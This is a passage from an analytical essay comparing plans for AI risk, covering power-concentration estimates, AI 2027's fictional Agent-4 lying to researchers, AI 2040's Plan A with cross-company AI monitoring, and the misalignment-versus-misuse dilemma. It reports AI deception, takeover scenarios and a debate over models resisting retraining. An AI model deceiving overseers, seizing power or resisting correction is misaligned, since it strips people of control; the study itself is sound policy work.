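Cotra would go further on access and require companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it. This would prevent a company from keeping its best AI secret, but it is almost the opposite of OpenAI's current procedure, in which employees use a model before the public does. Selling a model with hacking abilities like Astra's to anyone would also be dangerous. 80,000 Hours suggests wide access where that is safe, and otherwise access for several trusted parties, such as Congress and auditors. Even then, the company would probably have more computing power than its customers, so it could run many more copies of the model.

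Cotra would also require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and to make it difficult for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them otherwise. A third party would have to verify compliance with both rules, so a developer's promise in its own plan to follow them would provide little assurance. Obedience to the law offers more protection against a company leader than against a head of government, who may be able to change the law or choose the judges who interpret it.

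Altman has named the concentration of power as one of the two biggest risks facing AI, along with losing control of alignment (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*). OpenAI can therefore hardly treat measures against power concentration as outside its scope.

### How likely are the different routes?

In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (Forethought newsletter, 2026), Stefan Torges estimates the likelihood of several routes to extreme concentration of power. Torges gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment in time, so that AI reliably does what the people in charge of it intend.

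Torges considers a group to control the future if it can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it. This includes a group that sets the goals of the AI systems running the world and then steps back. The estimate excludes gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without anyone seizing it.

| Who gains control | How | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| The leader of an autocracy | The country overtakes the democracies and is first to build AI that can take over the world | 2–10%, one of the two largest routes |
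| A democratic head of government together with a leading AI company | They join forces | The other of the two largest routes |
| The leaders of the most powerful states | They make a deal with one another | Smaller than either of the two largest routes |
| The leader of an AI company, without a head of government | The company gets past its own government | About 8% for all such routes together |

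The autocratic leader already faces few checks at home and firmly controls the armed forces, but their country is behind in most aspects of AI. The country might catch up by stealing models, sabotaging competitors, investing heavily or adopting AI faster. If superintelligence takes a long time to arrive, Torges expects industrial strength to matter more, which would favour autocracies because they tend to save more and have fewer regulatory barriers.

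A company leader may have the best AI in the world, but the government of the country where they operate can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. This is the main reason Torges puts the company-only routes at just 8%.

### How much the numbers depend on judgement

Torges acknowledges that these numbers are rough. The range for each route comes partly from gut feeling and partly from a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. The total is the sum of the midpoints, which can be added because only one group can end up with control that nobody can take away. But the total is very sensitive to each range. The autocratic route contributes about 6 percentage points, and moving it to the bottom or top of its range would change the total to 19% or 27%.

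Most of the estimates also depend on whether one country can gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough of an edge to dominate everyone else. Without that, someone who took over a single country would still face the rest of the world. Torges puts the chance that a country could gain such an advantage at about 70% but is fairly uncertain. If the chance were 35%, the total would fall by nearly half.

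The assumptions about superintelligence and alignment make a large difference too. If there is only a 50% chance that both hold, the 23% falls to about 12%, plus the chance that a small group takes over using weaker or less reliable AI, which Torges does not estimate.

The other two works don't independently support the numbers either. Torges says that much of the analysis is already in the coup paper and the 80,000 Hours profile. Hadshar co-wrote the coup paper and wrote the profile, so the agreement among the three works partly reflects how one small group of researchers thinks. The estimates are most useful for comparing the routes and seeing which assumptions matter.

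### What the estimates mean for plans about developers

If Torges is roughly right, a plan that restrained only the leaders of AI companies would directly address about a third of the risk, because the other two thirds involve a head of government. A reader of Cotra's post similarly argued that a government is much more likely to take partial or full control of AI companies than to be overpowered by one. The executive branch might then decide what goals the most advanced models have and when companies may release them.

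Developers still matter a great deal to the government routes. A head of government who wants to join forces with an AI company needs the company to agree. The company-only figure is low because the government would want to stop the company, and such a partnership would remove that obstacle. A developer could commit in advance to refusing any request to train models that obey one official over the law. Making its models harder to steal, as the plans about misalignment already recommend, would also slow an autocracy trying to catch up.

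The 8% may be too low if governments are slow to notice what a company is doing. The company Cotra describes could keep its best AI internal, so officials would not know how capable it was. If it sold its AI instead, officials might be relying on that AI to warn them. In either case, the government's means of stopping the company would be of little use. A developer that regularly tells several independent bodies what its internal models can do would make the assumption behind the 8% more realistic.

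### Objections

Power might stay widely distributed even if nobody plans for this risk. AI may turn out to be less capable than these authors expect, or an intelligence explosion may end soon enough for rivals to catch up. Voters, journalists, civil servants and most people in power would lose from a takeover, and they would try to prevent one if they saw it coming. A would-be dictator might also hold back for fear that a misaligned AI would turn on them. 80,000 Hours accepts all of this and still considers the risk high enough to be very concerning. Even Torges's estimate leaves about a 75% chance that no small group takes control, but preparing is still worthwhile because a takeover would probably be permanent.

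80,000 Hours isn't convinced by the argument that concentrated power might not be so bad. On that argument, a ruler with no rivals could make everyone rich and would have less reason to repress people, because nobody could threaten the regime. But people who are willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits, and a ruler who doesn't need anyone's support has little incentive to keep treating them well. Even a kind ruler could make moral mistakes permanent, as if the Romans' views had become policy forever. AI could keep enforcing a dictator's values indefinitely, even after the dictator died.

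Some people might accept concentrated power because it could reduce other dangers. With no competitors, a single developer would have less reason to neglect safety, and fewer people would have access to AI that could help make biological weapons. 80,000 Hours replies that regulation, international agreements and better alignment research could reduce the same dangers without a dictator. The struggle to become the single developer might also make everyone take greater risks. 80,000 Hours considers it unclear how concentrated power would affect other AI risks overall.

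Efforts to prevent a takeover could backfire. Publicising how a small group might seize power could give ambitious people ideas, and if everyone suspects everyone else of planning it, some may try to act first. Closer government oversight of AI companies could stop a company leader but make it easier for officials to seize power. This last objection is serious for anyone who accepts Torges's estimates, which attribute more of the risk to heads of government than to companies alone. It is a reason to share oversight among legislatures, courts and independent auditors instead of giving it all to the executive. 80,000 Hours recommends using less adversarial language and focusing on measures that are hard to abuse, such as transparency and audits.

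Finally, the problem may be too hard. If one developer suddenly had godlike AI, that developer might alone decide what happened next. 80,000 Hours answers that it is too early to give up, because so few people have tried. It knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem, and in September 2025 the only public grant programme it knew of was worth $4 million. Preventing a takeover is also in the interests of most people who are powerful today, so campaigners have an unusually wide choice of allies.

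One reader thought the profile had overlooked the best option, banning superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. Another replied that AI might not have to be superintelligent to concentrate power dangerously, so a ban might have to cover AGI and start quite soon. A reader of Cotra's post similarly suggested stopping before AI can match human AI researchers. Such a ban would guard against both misaligned AI and ambitious company leaders, but governments would have to enforce it, which would give them more control over AI.

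## Independent plans that take on several risks at once

People could prevent an AI takeover and still end up under the permanent control of a few executives or officials. Some independent authors therefore think that planning for one risk is not enough. The most detailed plan covering several risks comes from the team behind a widely read forecast, and it is meant to avoid both of the forecast's endings.

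### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that automates its own AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, now works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. The authors published the story in April 2025 as a forecast and say it is not a recommendation. The story splits in the autumn of 2027, when OpenBrain is only a few months ahead of a Chinese rival and finds evidence that its best model, Agent-4, has been lying to its researchers.

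In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on. The American government uses the company's AI throughout the armed forces and lets the AI build robots on a huge scale. Once the AI has enough robots to do without people, it kills everyone with a biological weapon.

In the slowdown ending, the committee that oversees OpenBrain votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Researchers cut off the shared memory between copies of Agent-4, question the copies separately and catch them contradicting one another. They replace Agent-4 with a weaker model that reasons in readable English. The new model speeds up AI research 20-fold instead of 70-fold, but people can see when it is plotting. The researchers use what they learn from it to help build an aligned successor by January 2028.

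By this point in *AI 2027*, the danger is that the people who control the AI could use it to seize power. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the president has shut down the AGI projects of five American rivals and sold OpenBrain most of their computing power, raising its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. Some of the people in charge fantasise about taking over the world. A few executives could secretly rewrite the document that sets the models' goals to make the models loyal to them. Nobody tries this, because some don't want to, others fear that their allies or the AI would betray them, and anyone who can read a model's misaligned thoughts can probably also detect a hidden loyalty.

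Control passes to a committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. They must jointly approve any change to the models' goals, and each can read the others' conversations with the models. The committee gained control without a coup, and it has at most 20 members, fewer than the 25 that Torges uses as the threshold for extreme concentration of power.

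The committee mostly uses its power well, but nothing in the story forces it to. *AI 202X* quotes a closing note in which the authors write that they "don't endorse many actions in this slowdown ending" and that its technical assumptions are optimistic.

### Why aligned AI might not solve the rest

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the general case for planning for several risks at once in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They describe a common view that the outcome of superintelligence is "all or nothing". Either people fail to align AI and lose power permanently, or they succeed and use aligned AI to solve all their other problems. On this view, alignment is the only challenge that needs a plan.

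MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, and that people would then have to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another. Their examples include decisions about new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, races to claim resources in space, and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration.

People can't leave all of these decisions to aligned AI, because some will come up before AI is good enough to help and some opportunities will close early. For example, countries might agree fairly easily today on how to share resources in space, since none of them knows which countries will be able to take those resources. A country that had the rockets and AI to take them would have much less reason to negotiate.

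Karnofsky and Clymer hope that trustworthy AI will help with later problems, but it would come too late if someone had already used an earlier model to carry out a coup. *Keep The Future Human*, another independent plan, similarly argues that safeguards against misuse, such as training a model to refuse requests for bombs, do nothing about lost jobs, concentrated power or the replacement of human culture, because these can result from people using AI as its makers intended.

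Alignment could still deserve most of the effort, because a treaty on space would be worthless if a misaligned AI took over. But a government that plans only for alignment risks addressing the other problems too late.

### The deal in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project essay that Axios covered in July 2026, recommends a proposal called Plan A and presents it as a year-by-year story. Its six authors include Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Ryan Greenblatt, whose earlier work on misalignment shaped the checklist for AI companies. They think most policy proposals fail when somebody tries to write a detailed, plausible account of how they would succeed, and they wanted to test their own proposal that way.

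In the story, AI dominates the 2028 American election, and the new president has five main options.

| Plan | What the United States does | What worries the authors |
|---|---|---|
| D | Lets its companies race | AI improves itself with little supervision, and a tiny group may end up in command of it |
| C | Adds safeguards that cost no more than a few months, to stay ahead of China | A few months are probably too short to solve alignment |
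| B | Does the same and also tries to hold back Chinese AI, perhaps by sabotage | The same shortage of time, with a greater risk of conflict |
| A | Makes a verified deal with China to slow down | Regulators may approve a dangerous system, or the deal may collapse |
| S | Agrees with other countries to stop developing new AI | The agreement may break down before anyone has solved the underlying problems |

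Kokotajlo explained Plan A's four principles in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in late July 2026. The most important principle is to buy time. The two countries ban intelligence explosions, so AI keeps improving at roughly its historical pace. In the story, they reach a deal in 2029 and pause for about six months to set up inspections. Development then continues until AI matches the best human experts in the mid-2030s. After another long pause, superintelligence arrives in 2040.

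The next principle is total research transparency. Under it, companies would publish what happens in the data centres where they train models, including their designs, methods and alignment techniques. They would keep the weights private, along with what happens in the data centres that serve customers.

Broad diffusion means that many companies in many countries have AI of similar quality. It should follow from the first two principles, because others will catch up if nobody can race ahead and everyone can read the leaders' methods.

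Finally, progress must be reversible. If the deal collapsed after several years, the world would have far more computing power than before, and a new race would be faster than the old one. Each country would therefore be able to destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal. The chips might need a regular code from the rival to keep working. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could seize the other's without attacking its home territory.

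The countries don't need to trust each other, because rapid AI progress depends on large data centres that are hard to hide. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, reports in *Introducing Plan A* that the authors expect inspectors to trace 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Some people expect a small secret project to be much faster than that. Kokotajlo replies that they should be even more alarmed about the present race, because if so few chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the biggest companies could probably do it in a few months.

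Kokotajlo ranks the five problems that Plan A addresses, from most to least worrying, as loss of control, concentration of power, world war, the loss of jobs, and misuse by weak actors such as terrorists. Digital beings, which MacAskill and Moorhouse include, are not among the five. Plan A does have proposals for sharing out space, in an epilogue and a supplement. Alexander says the authors moved them there because they worried about putting off policymakers in Washington.

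### Loss of control

Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the race continues. New kinds of AI systems would arrive within weeks of one another, and their work would be too complex for people to check.

Plan A gives researchers about a decade to deal with this. They begin with AI control, in which systems from different companies monitor one another while teams of attackers look for weaknesses in the monitoring. This should contain AI of roughly human ability even if it is misaligned.

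Researchers then improve the training until they have expert-level AI that is honest in ordinary conditions. For example, they remove tasks that a model can complete only by cheating. Vast numbers of these AIs spend the second pause looking for a way to align AI that also holds in untested situations. If they don't find one, the pause can continue.

This is much better than the three-month delay in Hobbhahn's plan. A company with years to spare could keep its models reasoning in readable text even if a less readable design were five times as efficient. OpenAI's difficulty in monitoring Astra suggests readable reasoning could be worth that loss of efficiency.

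But extra time helps only if people can recognise a dangerous system. The authors most fear that regulators will approve an AI that looks safe and isn't, probably in the first few years, when they have the least experience. According to Kokotajlo, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about misaligned AI, expect such a mistake before anyone has honest AI experts to help. Kokotajlo believes the problem is probably solvable if countries carry out Plan A very well, but he doesn't expect people to solve it in time in the real world.

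Even if the plan in *AI 2040* succeeds completely, people would deliberately give up some control. Around 2040, governments would let aligned AI guard nuclear weapons and refuse to take part in coups, while people continued to make ordinary policy. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that largely endorses the authors' advice, observes that they seem careful not to call this handover wise. One of the authors agreed in the comments on the launch post that it may be very difficult to make AI good enough at philosophy for such a role, and wished they had thought about it more carefully.

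### Concentration of power

Diffusion is Plan A's main protection against a company or government with an AI monopoly. Transparency makes it harder to build secret loyalties or hidden biases into a model. Kokotajlo mentions an experiment in which Claude was more likely to recommend the better-paid of two jobs when the employer was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. If Anthropic had to publish its training records, outsiders could judge whether the bias was deliberate.

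These measures directly address secret loyalties and exclusive access, two of the risk factors Davidson and colleagues identify. They do less about a leader who openly commands a loyal workforce, because the published records would show how a company trained a model but probably not what a president later ordered it to do.

Kokotajlo acknowledges that transparency would not be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator. In one of the team's war games, developers successfully aligned their AI, but the American president still became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

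Plan A ranks concentrated power second among the risks it addresses, but it would give heads of government a lot of influence over AI, because each country would regulate its own companies. Torges attributes about two-thirds of the risk of extreme power concentration to scenarios that involve such leaders. Kokotajlo suggests that the Supreme Court or a committee of Congress could oversee the president's decisions about AI, but says this needs more research, which leaves a large gap in the plan.

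### War between great powers

A country that expects a rival's superintelligence to make its own nuclear weapons useless might attack before that happens. Plan A reduces this fear by letting other countries catch up. It also gives them a growing economic reason to keep the peace, because they would lose all the data centres they had built since the deal if it broke down.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the paper on AI-enabled coups, sees a problem with this. If, say, China broke the deal in 2035 and the United States destroyed its new data centres, China would destroy America's, and both countries would lose much of their economies. So an American president might prefer to do nothing. The intelligence explosion would then go ahead with much more computing power than if there had never been a deal. Davidson would limit the construction of data centres and let software improve instead, since anyone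 who broke that deal would need years to build more data centres.

Kokotajlo replies that a data centre can be destroyed but an algorithm can't be uninvented, and that spare computing power would make it easier to use safer but less efficient AI. He also argues that a country would accept the economic damage if it feared the alternative enough. Still, he calls Davidson's version reasonable and says he would be very happy with it.

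Davidson's objection is strong because the threat becomes less believable as the plan succeeds. The more each country's economy depends on its new data centres, the more that country would lose by punishing a cheat.

### Jobs

In the story, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. AI and robots do most of the work, and the economy grows so fast that governments limit growth to about one doubling a year by capping computing power and robots and selling permits. They use the revenue to pay every citizen a dividend. According to Alexander, the dividend starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for rapidly falling prices.

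The dividend would probably solve the problem of income if growth were close to this fast. If growth were much slower, there would be less to share, but AI would presumably also have replaced fewer workers.

In addition to the problem of money, Kokotajlo, like Hadshar, worries that governments will care less about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". Plan A proposes giving voters honest AI advisers that help them understand policy and monitor politicians. It is much harder to predict whether well-informed people with no economic leverage could influence a government than to predict the size of a dividend.

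In the story, foreigners also receive a smaller dividend than Americans. Kokotajlo says the authors included this because they thought it was realistic, and that they would prefer equal payments in the long run.

### Misuse by weak actors

Misuse is the main risk in most developers' release policies, but it comes last on Kokotajlo's list. He expects defenders to have more money and better AI than criminals or terrorists. Biological weapons may be an exception, because one terrorist with a very good pathogen might do more damage than any number of defenders could prevent.

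Plan A would keep the weights secret, train models to refuse dangerous requests, and invest heavily in defences such as those in OpenAI's resilience programme. Kokotajlo admits that this answer may be even less satisfying than the others.

Publishing all AI research could make misuse worse. A commenter on the launch post pointed out that people might use newly published techniques to improve models that anyone can already download. Nobody could withdraw the techniques afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the principle of reversibility. The plan seems weakest here, and a government that adopted it would still need much of the work on misuse that developers already do.

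### The authors' own odds

The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it happens, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Together, these figures imply about a 4–17% chance that countries adopt the plan and avoid total catastrophe.

The 15% may be too low. Replying to a reader, the authors put the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040 at about 50%. A 50% chance of returning to a race in which loss of control is more likely than not would alone put the risk above 25%. The 15% makes sense only if many of the failures are mild, or if several years of extra research leave people much better prepared for the race that follows.

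The team's war games provide a little evidence. In about ten of the roughly 100 games, the United States and China already wanted a deal like Plan A at the start, and these games had much better outcomes on average. Some still failed badly. In roughly two, the players restricted computing power without any insight into how companies used it, and they learned little about alignment. In one of those, a new administration then removed the limits and misaligned AI took over. The games provide almost no evidence about whether the two countries would want a deal, because the organisers assumed that they did.

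### Dependence on governments

Plan A covers more risks than the plans by Hobbhahn and Clymer, but it does so by relying on governments for nearly everything. A developer can improve its own security and monitoring, but it can't inspect Chinese data centres, stop its rivals from starting an intelligence explosion or pay a dividend to every citizen. If it were the only one to publish its research, it would mostly help competitors that kept theirs secret. Plan A may therefore reduce none of the five risks it addresses if two rival governments don't act.

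Alexander acknowledges that America "makes only good choices" in the story, while other countries behave as they naturally would. The United States gives up its lead in algorithms but keeps its lead in computing power. Some readers doubt that China would accept this.

A reader of the announcement of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* found another political assumption, which is that nobody in the story proposes a government takeover of the AI companies. Yet by 2028, voters are angry with the companies and candidates are competing to offer drastic solutions. The Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry in an emergency, might provide the authority for a takeover. A president in *AI 2027* used that law to combine the leading AI projects, so it's odd that *AI 2040* leaves the option out.

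Kokotajlo agrees that companies won't adopt total transparency voluntarily, but he argues that governments could compel them and that what governments will consider can change very quickly. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union became allies after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. More recently, the Trump administration went from opposing AI regulation to blocking the deployment of a Claude model over fears that people could get around its safeguards. In several war games, leaders agreed on a drastic shutdown after an AI escaped, though usually too late.

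Alexander adds that governments in a crisis tend to adopt whatever plausible plan is ready. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies to those who say Plan A will never happen, "Not with that attitude." He writes that if they are right, they should start working on an alternative.

This is a good defence of writing the plan down, but it is much less help to a developer that has to decide what to do next year if governments have done nothing. The timing has also become worse. In the story, the United States and China don't reach their deal until 2029, but in November 2026 the AI Futures Project said in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

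Kokotajlo had already changed his mind about the order of events. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts, argued that the story makes American regulation depend too much on China. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. One tentative idea is to make companies use 80% of their computing power for customers and only 20% for research and training, down from perhaps half today. He guesses that this would slow AI progress by 25–50%. It would slow China too, because Chinese companies copy much of what American ones discover.

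That would still require action by a government, but only one, and officials could check it without reading anyone's research. Meanwhile, companies could develop the monitoring devices a later deal would need. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would then add at most about 1% to the price of each new data centre.

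## Whether protection against one risk worsens another

Some measures that reduce one risk from AI increase another, so a government can't simply take the best plan for each risk and carry them all out. For example, Plan A calls for publishing all AI research, which would make secret loyalties harder to hide but would also help people improve downloadable models.

Whether protection against one risk worsens another matters most for plans that concentrate on misalignment. These plans would also partly address power concentration if alignment work restrained the people who run AI companies, but they would need separate measures against it if alignment work mainly gave those people more obedient AI systems.

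### Obedient AI and the people who command it

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes a possible dilemma about AGI. The paper uses "AGI" for AI that is much better than people at virtually all intellectual work, which most plans would call superintelligence.

A highly capable AI that is misaligned may take control from people, because power and resources would help it pursue almost any goal and it could probably get them. If the AI is aligned, it does what some person or group wants, which gives them the means to take control instead.

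The second danger arises only if developers at least partly solve the first. A would-be dictator needs AI that reliably carries out a plan with many steps, which a misaligned system won't do. Torges's 23% estimate assumes developers have solved alignment, so it is a rough guess at this second danger.

### Objections to the dilemma

One objection is that a misaligned AI might not seek extreme power, because a specialised method may serve its goal better and a bid for world control could take a lot of resources. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the AI could use the specialised method and also seek power, just as people who drink enough water still look after their health in other ways. For a sufficiently superior AI, taking control might also take few resources. The objection is stronger for a goal like "have fun tonight", to which extreme power adds little, than for "maximize pleasure",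 which has no limit in time or space.

Another objection is that training might give an AI many separate habits, each triggered by particular situations, rather than an overall goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect such an AI to learn to plan, because planning is useful for so many tasks, and an AI that plans would recognize that power is useful. Even an AI that couldn't plan might acquire power-seeking habits if they had worked in training.

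They claim only that these replies make the danger credible. The objections still suggest a possible way to reduce it, because a misaligned AI might be less likely to attempt a takeover if it had limited goals or relied on habits instead of planning.

The main objection to the claim that alignment creates a risk of misuse is that developers could align AI with everyone. An AI that gave weight to everyone whose interests matter morally would have no outside group to harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this in principle, so they don't think alignment creates that risk by definition. But in practice, anyone who can retrain the model can replace its goals with their own.

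Alignment also comes in degrees. A model might be aligned enough not to take over, but not enough to carry out someone's long secret plan. Another might be controllable enough to help with one catastrophic attack and still have goals that make a takeover likely.

Protecting against misuse can increase the risk of misalignment, and vice versa. With static alignment, an AI's goals match a group's current goals but may not match its later ones. This makes the AI harder to misuse, because a tyrant can't keep redirecting it, but the AI could become misaligned as the group's goals change. With dynamic alignment, the AI's goals change with the group's, which avoids this misalignment but allows longer and more sophisticated misuse.

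The same difficulty affects AI that accepts correction, which Bowman's checklist treats as a possible substitute for fully solving alignment. People who can correct an AI's goals can also repurpose it. In the online discussion of the paper on AI-enabled coups, participants disagreed about what to do instead. One wanted models to have some notion of a good purpose and to resist attempts to subvert it. Another objected that nobody could change those values if they turned out to be terrible.

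A model could in principle refuse to help with a coup without resisting anyone who shuts it down or retrains it. A leader who wanted its help would first have to retrain it. That would be a much bigger obstacle at a company where several people must approve any change to training than at one where the leader can order the change alone.

### Which techniques make misuse easier

Whether alignment increases misuse therefore depends on the techniques that developers use and on who has access to them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine several.

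| Technique | What it does | How it could help someone misuse AI |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | Trains a model towards answers that people or another AI rate highly | It makes the model more useful to people with harmful aims, and anyone who can retrain the model can use it to change the model's goals |
| Representation engineering | Changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, for example to make it more honest | The same method can make a model less honest or more power-seeking, though it requires access to the model's internals |
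| Accepting correction | Lets people change an AI's goals | Whoever controls the AI can give it harmful goals |
| Robustness | Keeps behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile | There is no direct route, though robustness could make badly chosen goals harder to change |

Making a model more helpful can align it better with its users in one sense, but also make it more dangerous. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) gives the example of an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with feedback to be as helpful as possible but not yet to be harmless. When a tester pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named some of them. OpenAI never intended to release that version.

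Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also point out that no company had stopped users from getting around its safeguards. That is still true, but GPT-6 Astra refuses far more disguised requests for help with cyberattacks than its predecessor did. Better alignment with the developer therefore seems to reduce misuse by customers. It does not prevent misuse by people inside the company who can retrain the model, so the tradeoff is probably strongest for them.

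Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that the size of the effect is an empirical question. Even if the effect were unavoidable, alignment could still be worthwhile. Suppose, for illustration, that a technique cut the chance of an AI takeover from 20% to 5% and raised the chance of a human takeover from 2% to 8%. The combined chance would fall from 22% to 13%. Someone who considered only misalignment would overstate the benefit as 15 percentage points instead of 9.

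### When alignment work helps the wrong people

Guest and colleagues wrote for governments, charities and others who fund alignment research in the public interest. They define alignment as AI acting as its developer intended. An aligned model is more likely to refuse to help a customer who wants a biological weapon, but if the developer has bad intentions, better alignment makes it easier for the developer to cause harm.

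Some researchers use the term "bad principal problem" for the risk that aligning AI makes it easier to misuse. The principal is whoever the AI is aligned with. Alignment makes the AI both more helpful to the principal and less risky for them to use. For example, a totalitarian government might hesitate to run its surveillance on AI that could cause a catastrophic accident, and alignment would remove that reason to hesitate.

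The proposed remedies are mostly meant to keep powerful AI away from malicious people. Governments could license developers, control access to large computing clusters and limit the publication of model weights. Weights matter because someone who steals them can align the model with their own goals. By 2023, researchers could remove most of a language model's safety features for a few hundred dollars on consumer computers.

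These remedies would work best against outsiders. They depend on officials recognising a malicious developer in advance, which would be difficult if the person already ran a respected company. They would not protect against a malicious government that issued the licences itself.

### When alignment work speeds up AI

Alignment research can also increase risk by making AI more capable sooner. Guest and colleagues call this the relative progress problem. They want safeguards to advance faster than dangerous abilities, but some alignment work may speed up the abilities more.

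Protection against one risk can worsen another mainly because the same techniques often make AI both safer and more useful. A more useful model earns more money, which its developer can spend on training the next one, and it can also help with the research. Alignment work sometimes produces ideas for better models. One group that increased the amount of text a model could handle wrote that this "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability research. Warnings about AI can also attract competitors. Concern about AI risk played some part in the founding of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI.

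Guest and colleagues think the last two effects may now be small, because so many people already work on making AI more capable. The effect of usefulness is harder to dismiss. Karnofsky, Hobbhahn and Clymer all hope that trustworthy AI will speed up safety research, but a company could use the same AI to speed up the rest of its work, leaving less time to deal with job losses, new weapons or concentrated power.

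Guest and colleagues recommend that funders favour projects that reduce risk more than they increase usefulness, and that funders ask critics to test whether a project would do so before funding it. They also suggest sharing some findings only with people who work on safeguards. This restriction is almost the opposite of the research transparency in Plan A, and they acknowledge that it would make the findings harder to check and build on.

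Partly successful alignment work can also be dangerous. Suppose that releasing a model would bring society benefits worth 10 units, of which the developer would get 5. A catastrophe would cause society a loss of 1,000 units, of which the developer would bear 50. The developer gains from a release if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but society gains only if it is below 1%. Alignment work that reduced the chance from 20% to 5% would therefore lead a self-interested developer to release a model that it would otherwise have kept back. Guest and colleagues call the range between 1% and 10% a "dangerous valley". A regulator who could block the release would solve this problem, as would further alignment work that brought the chance below 1%.

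### Restricted and wide access

Decisions about access create a second conflict. If a company restricts a powerful model, fewer criminals can use it, but its power stays with the company's leaders and whoever they choose to share it with. If the company publishes the weights, more people can check and compete with it, but anyone can remove the safeguards.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider the overall effect of publishing a model's weights uncertain, because it makes careless use and misuse easier but also helps independent researchers study safety and reduces the concentration of power. Guest and colleagues prefer to let people use powerful models through a service that the developer controls. This prevents users from altering the weights but leaves the developer in charge of who gets access.

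Developers had to make such choices in 2026. In *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), OpenAI rejected both releasing AI with strong hacking abilities without restrictions and limiting it to a few selected organisations. It preferred several levels of access for defenders, with stricter vetting and monitoring for more powerful models. Small hospitals and water companies that couldn't run such models themselves would get help through security firms. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) contrasted this approach with Anthropic's tighter restrictions.

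OpenAI argued that these abilities would almost certainly spread worldwide, so defenders should use them first. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called the present a "defender's window" that might soon close. The approach gives more people protection, but OpenAI still decides who counts as a trusted defender. The April plan also includes tighter controls on employees' access, but it does not identify anyone who would apply them to the company's leaders.

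Discoveries made with AI raise the same problem. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

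This was a reasonable way to protect the public while organisations switch to newer encryption without these weaknesses. In the meantime, two companies and one government have knowledge that other people can't check or use to defend themselves. Such a secret could be valuable to a government that wanted to spy on its opponents.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, by the cryptographer Goldwasser (2026), supports careful disclosure but not slower research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the recent findings support the argument. If two companies found weaknesses separately, a third probably could too.

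Replacing the weak encryption would ease the conflict, because the secret would then be less useful to both criminals and insiders. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027. A restriction is easier to justify when it allows time for a repair like this and ends once the repair is complete. Restricting an ability with no such repair, such as superhuman political strategy, is harder to justify because the restriction might never end.

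### Why a coup could help misaligned AI

One participant in the discussion of the coup paper raised a stronger challenge to work on power concentration, suggesting that preventing coups could do more harm than good. The participant supposed that a human takeover would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. If a human takeover also ended the race to build AI, and so prevented an AI takeover, it might be the better outcome.

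The reply was that an attempted AI-enabled coup would also make it much easier for AI to take over. Most people would oppose the coup, so its leader couldn't easily use people to supervise the AI and would have to trust AI systems to seize power and then hand it over. If the systems did hand it over, that would suggest that alignment had been going well and that an AI takeover had been unlikely anyway. On this view, a successful coup would mostly replace futures in which nobody takes over.

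The first half of the reply is convincing, because a misaligned AI would have a much easier task if a president or chief executive gave it control of armies and governments than if it had to defeat them by itself. The second half is less certain. Another participant pointed out that a misaligned AI might keep serving the new ruler until it had enough power that it no longer needed one. In that case, obedience just after a coup would be weak evidence of alignment. A coup in one country also might not end the international race.

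The person who replied also conceded that if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad, anyone trying to prevent coups would need to check how each measure affected the risk from misaligned AI. That check is worth making whatever the ratio, since a measure such as spreading the most capable models among more companies might prevent a monopoly but make a dangerous race harder to stop.

### Measures that reduce several risks

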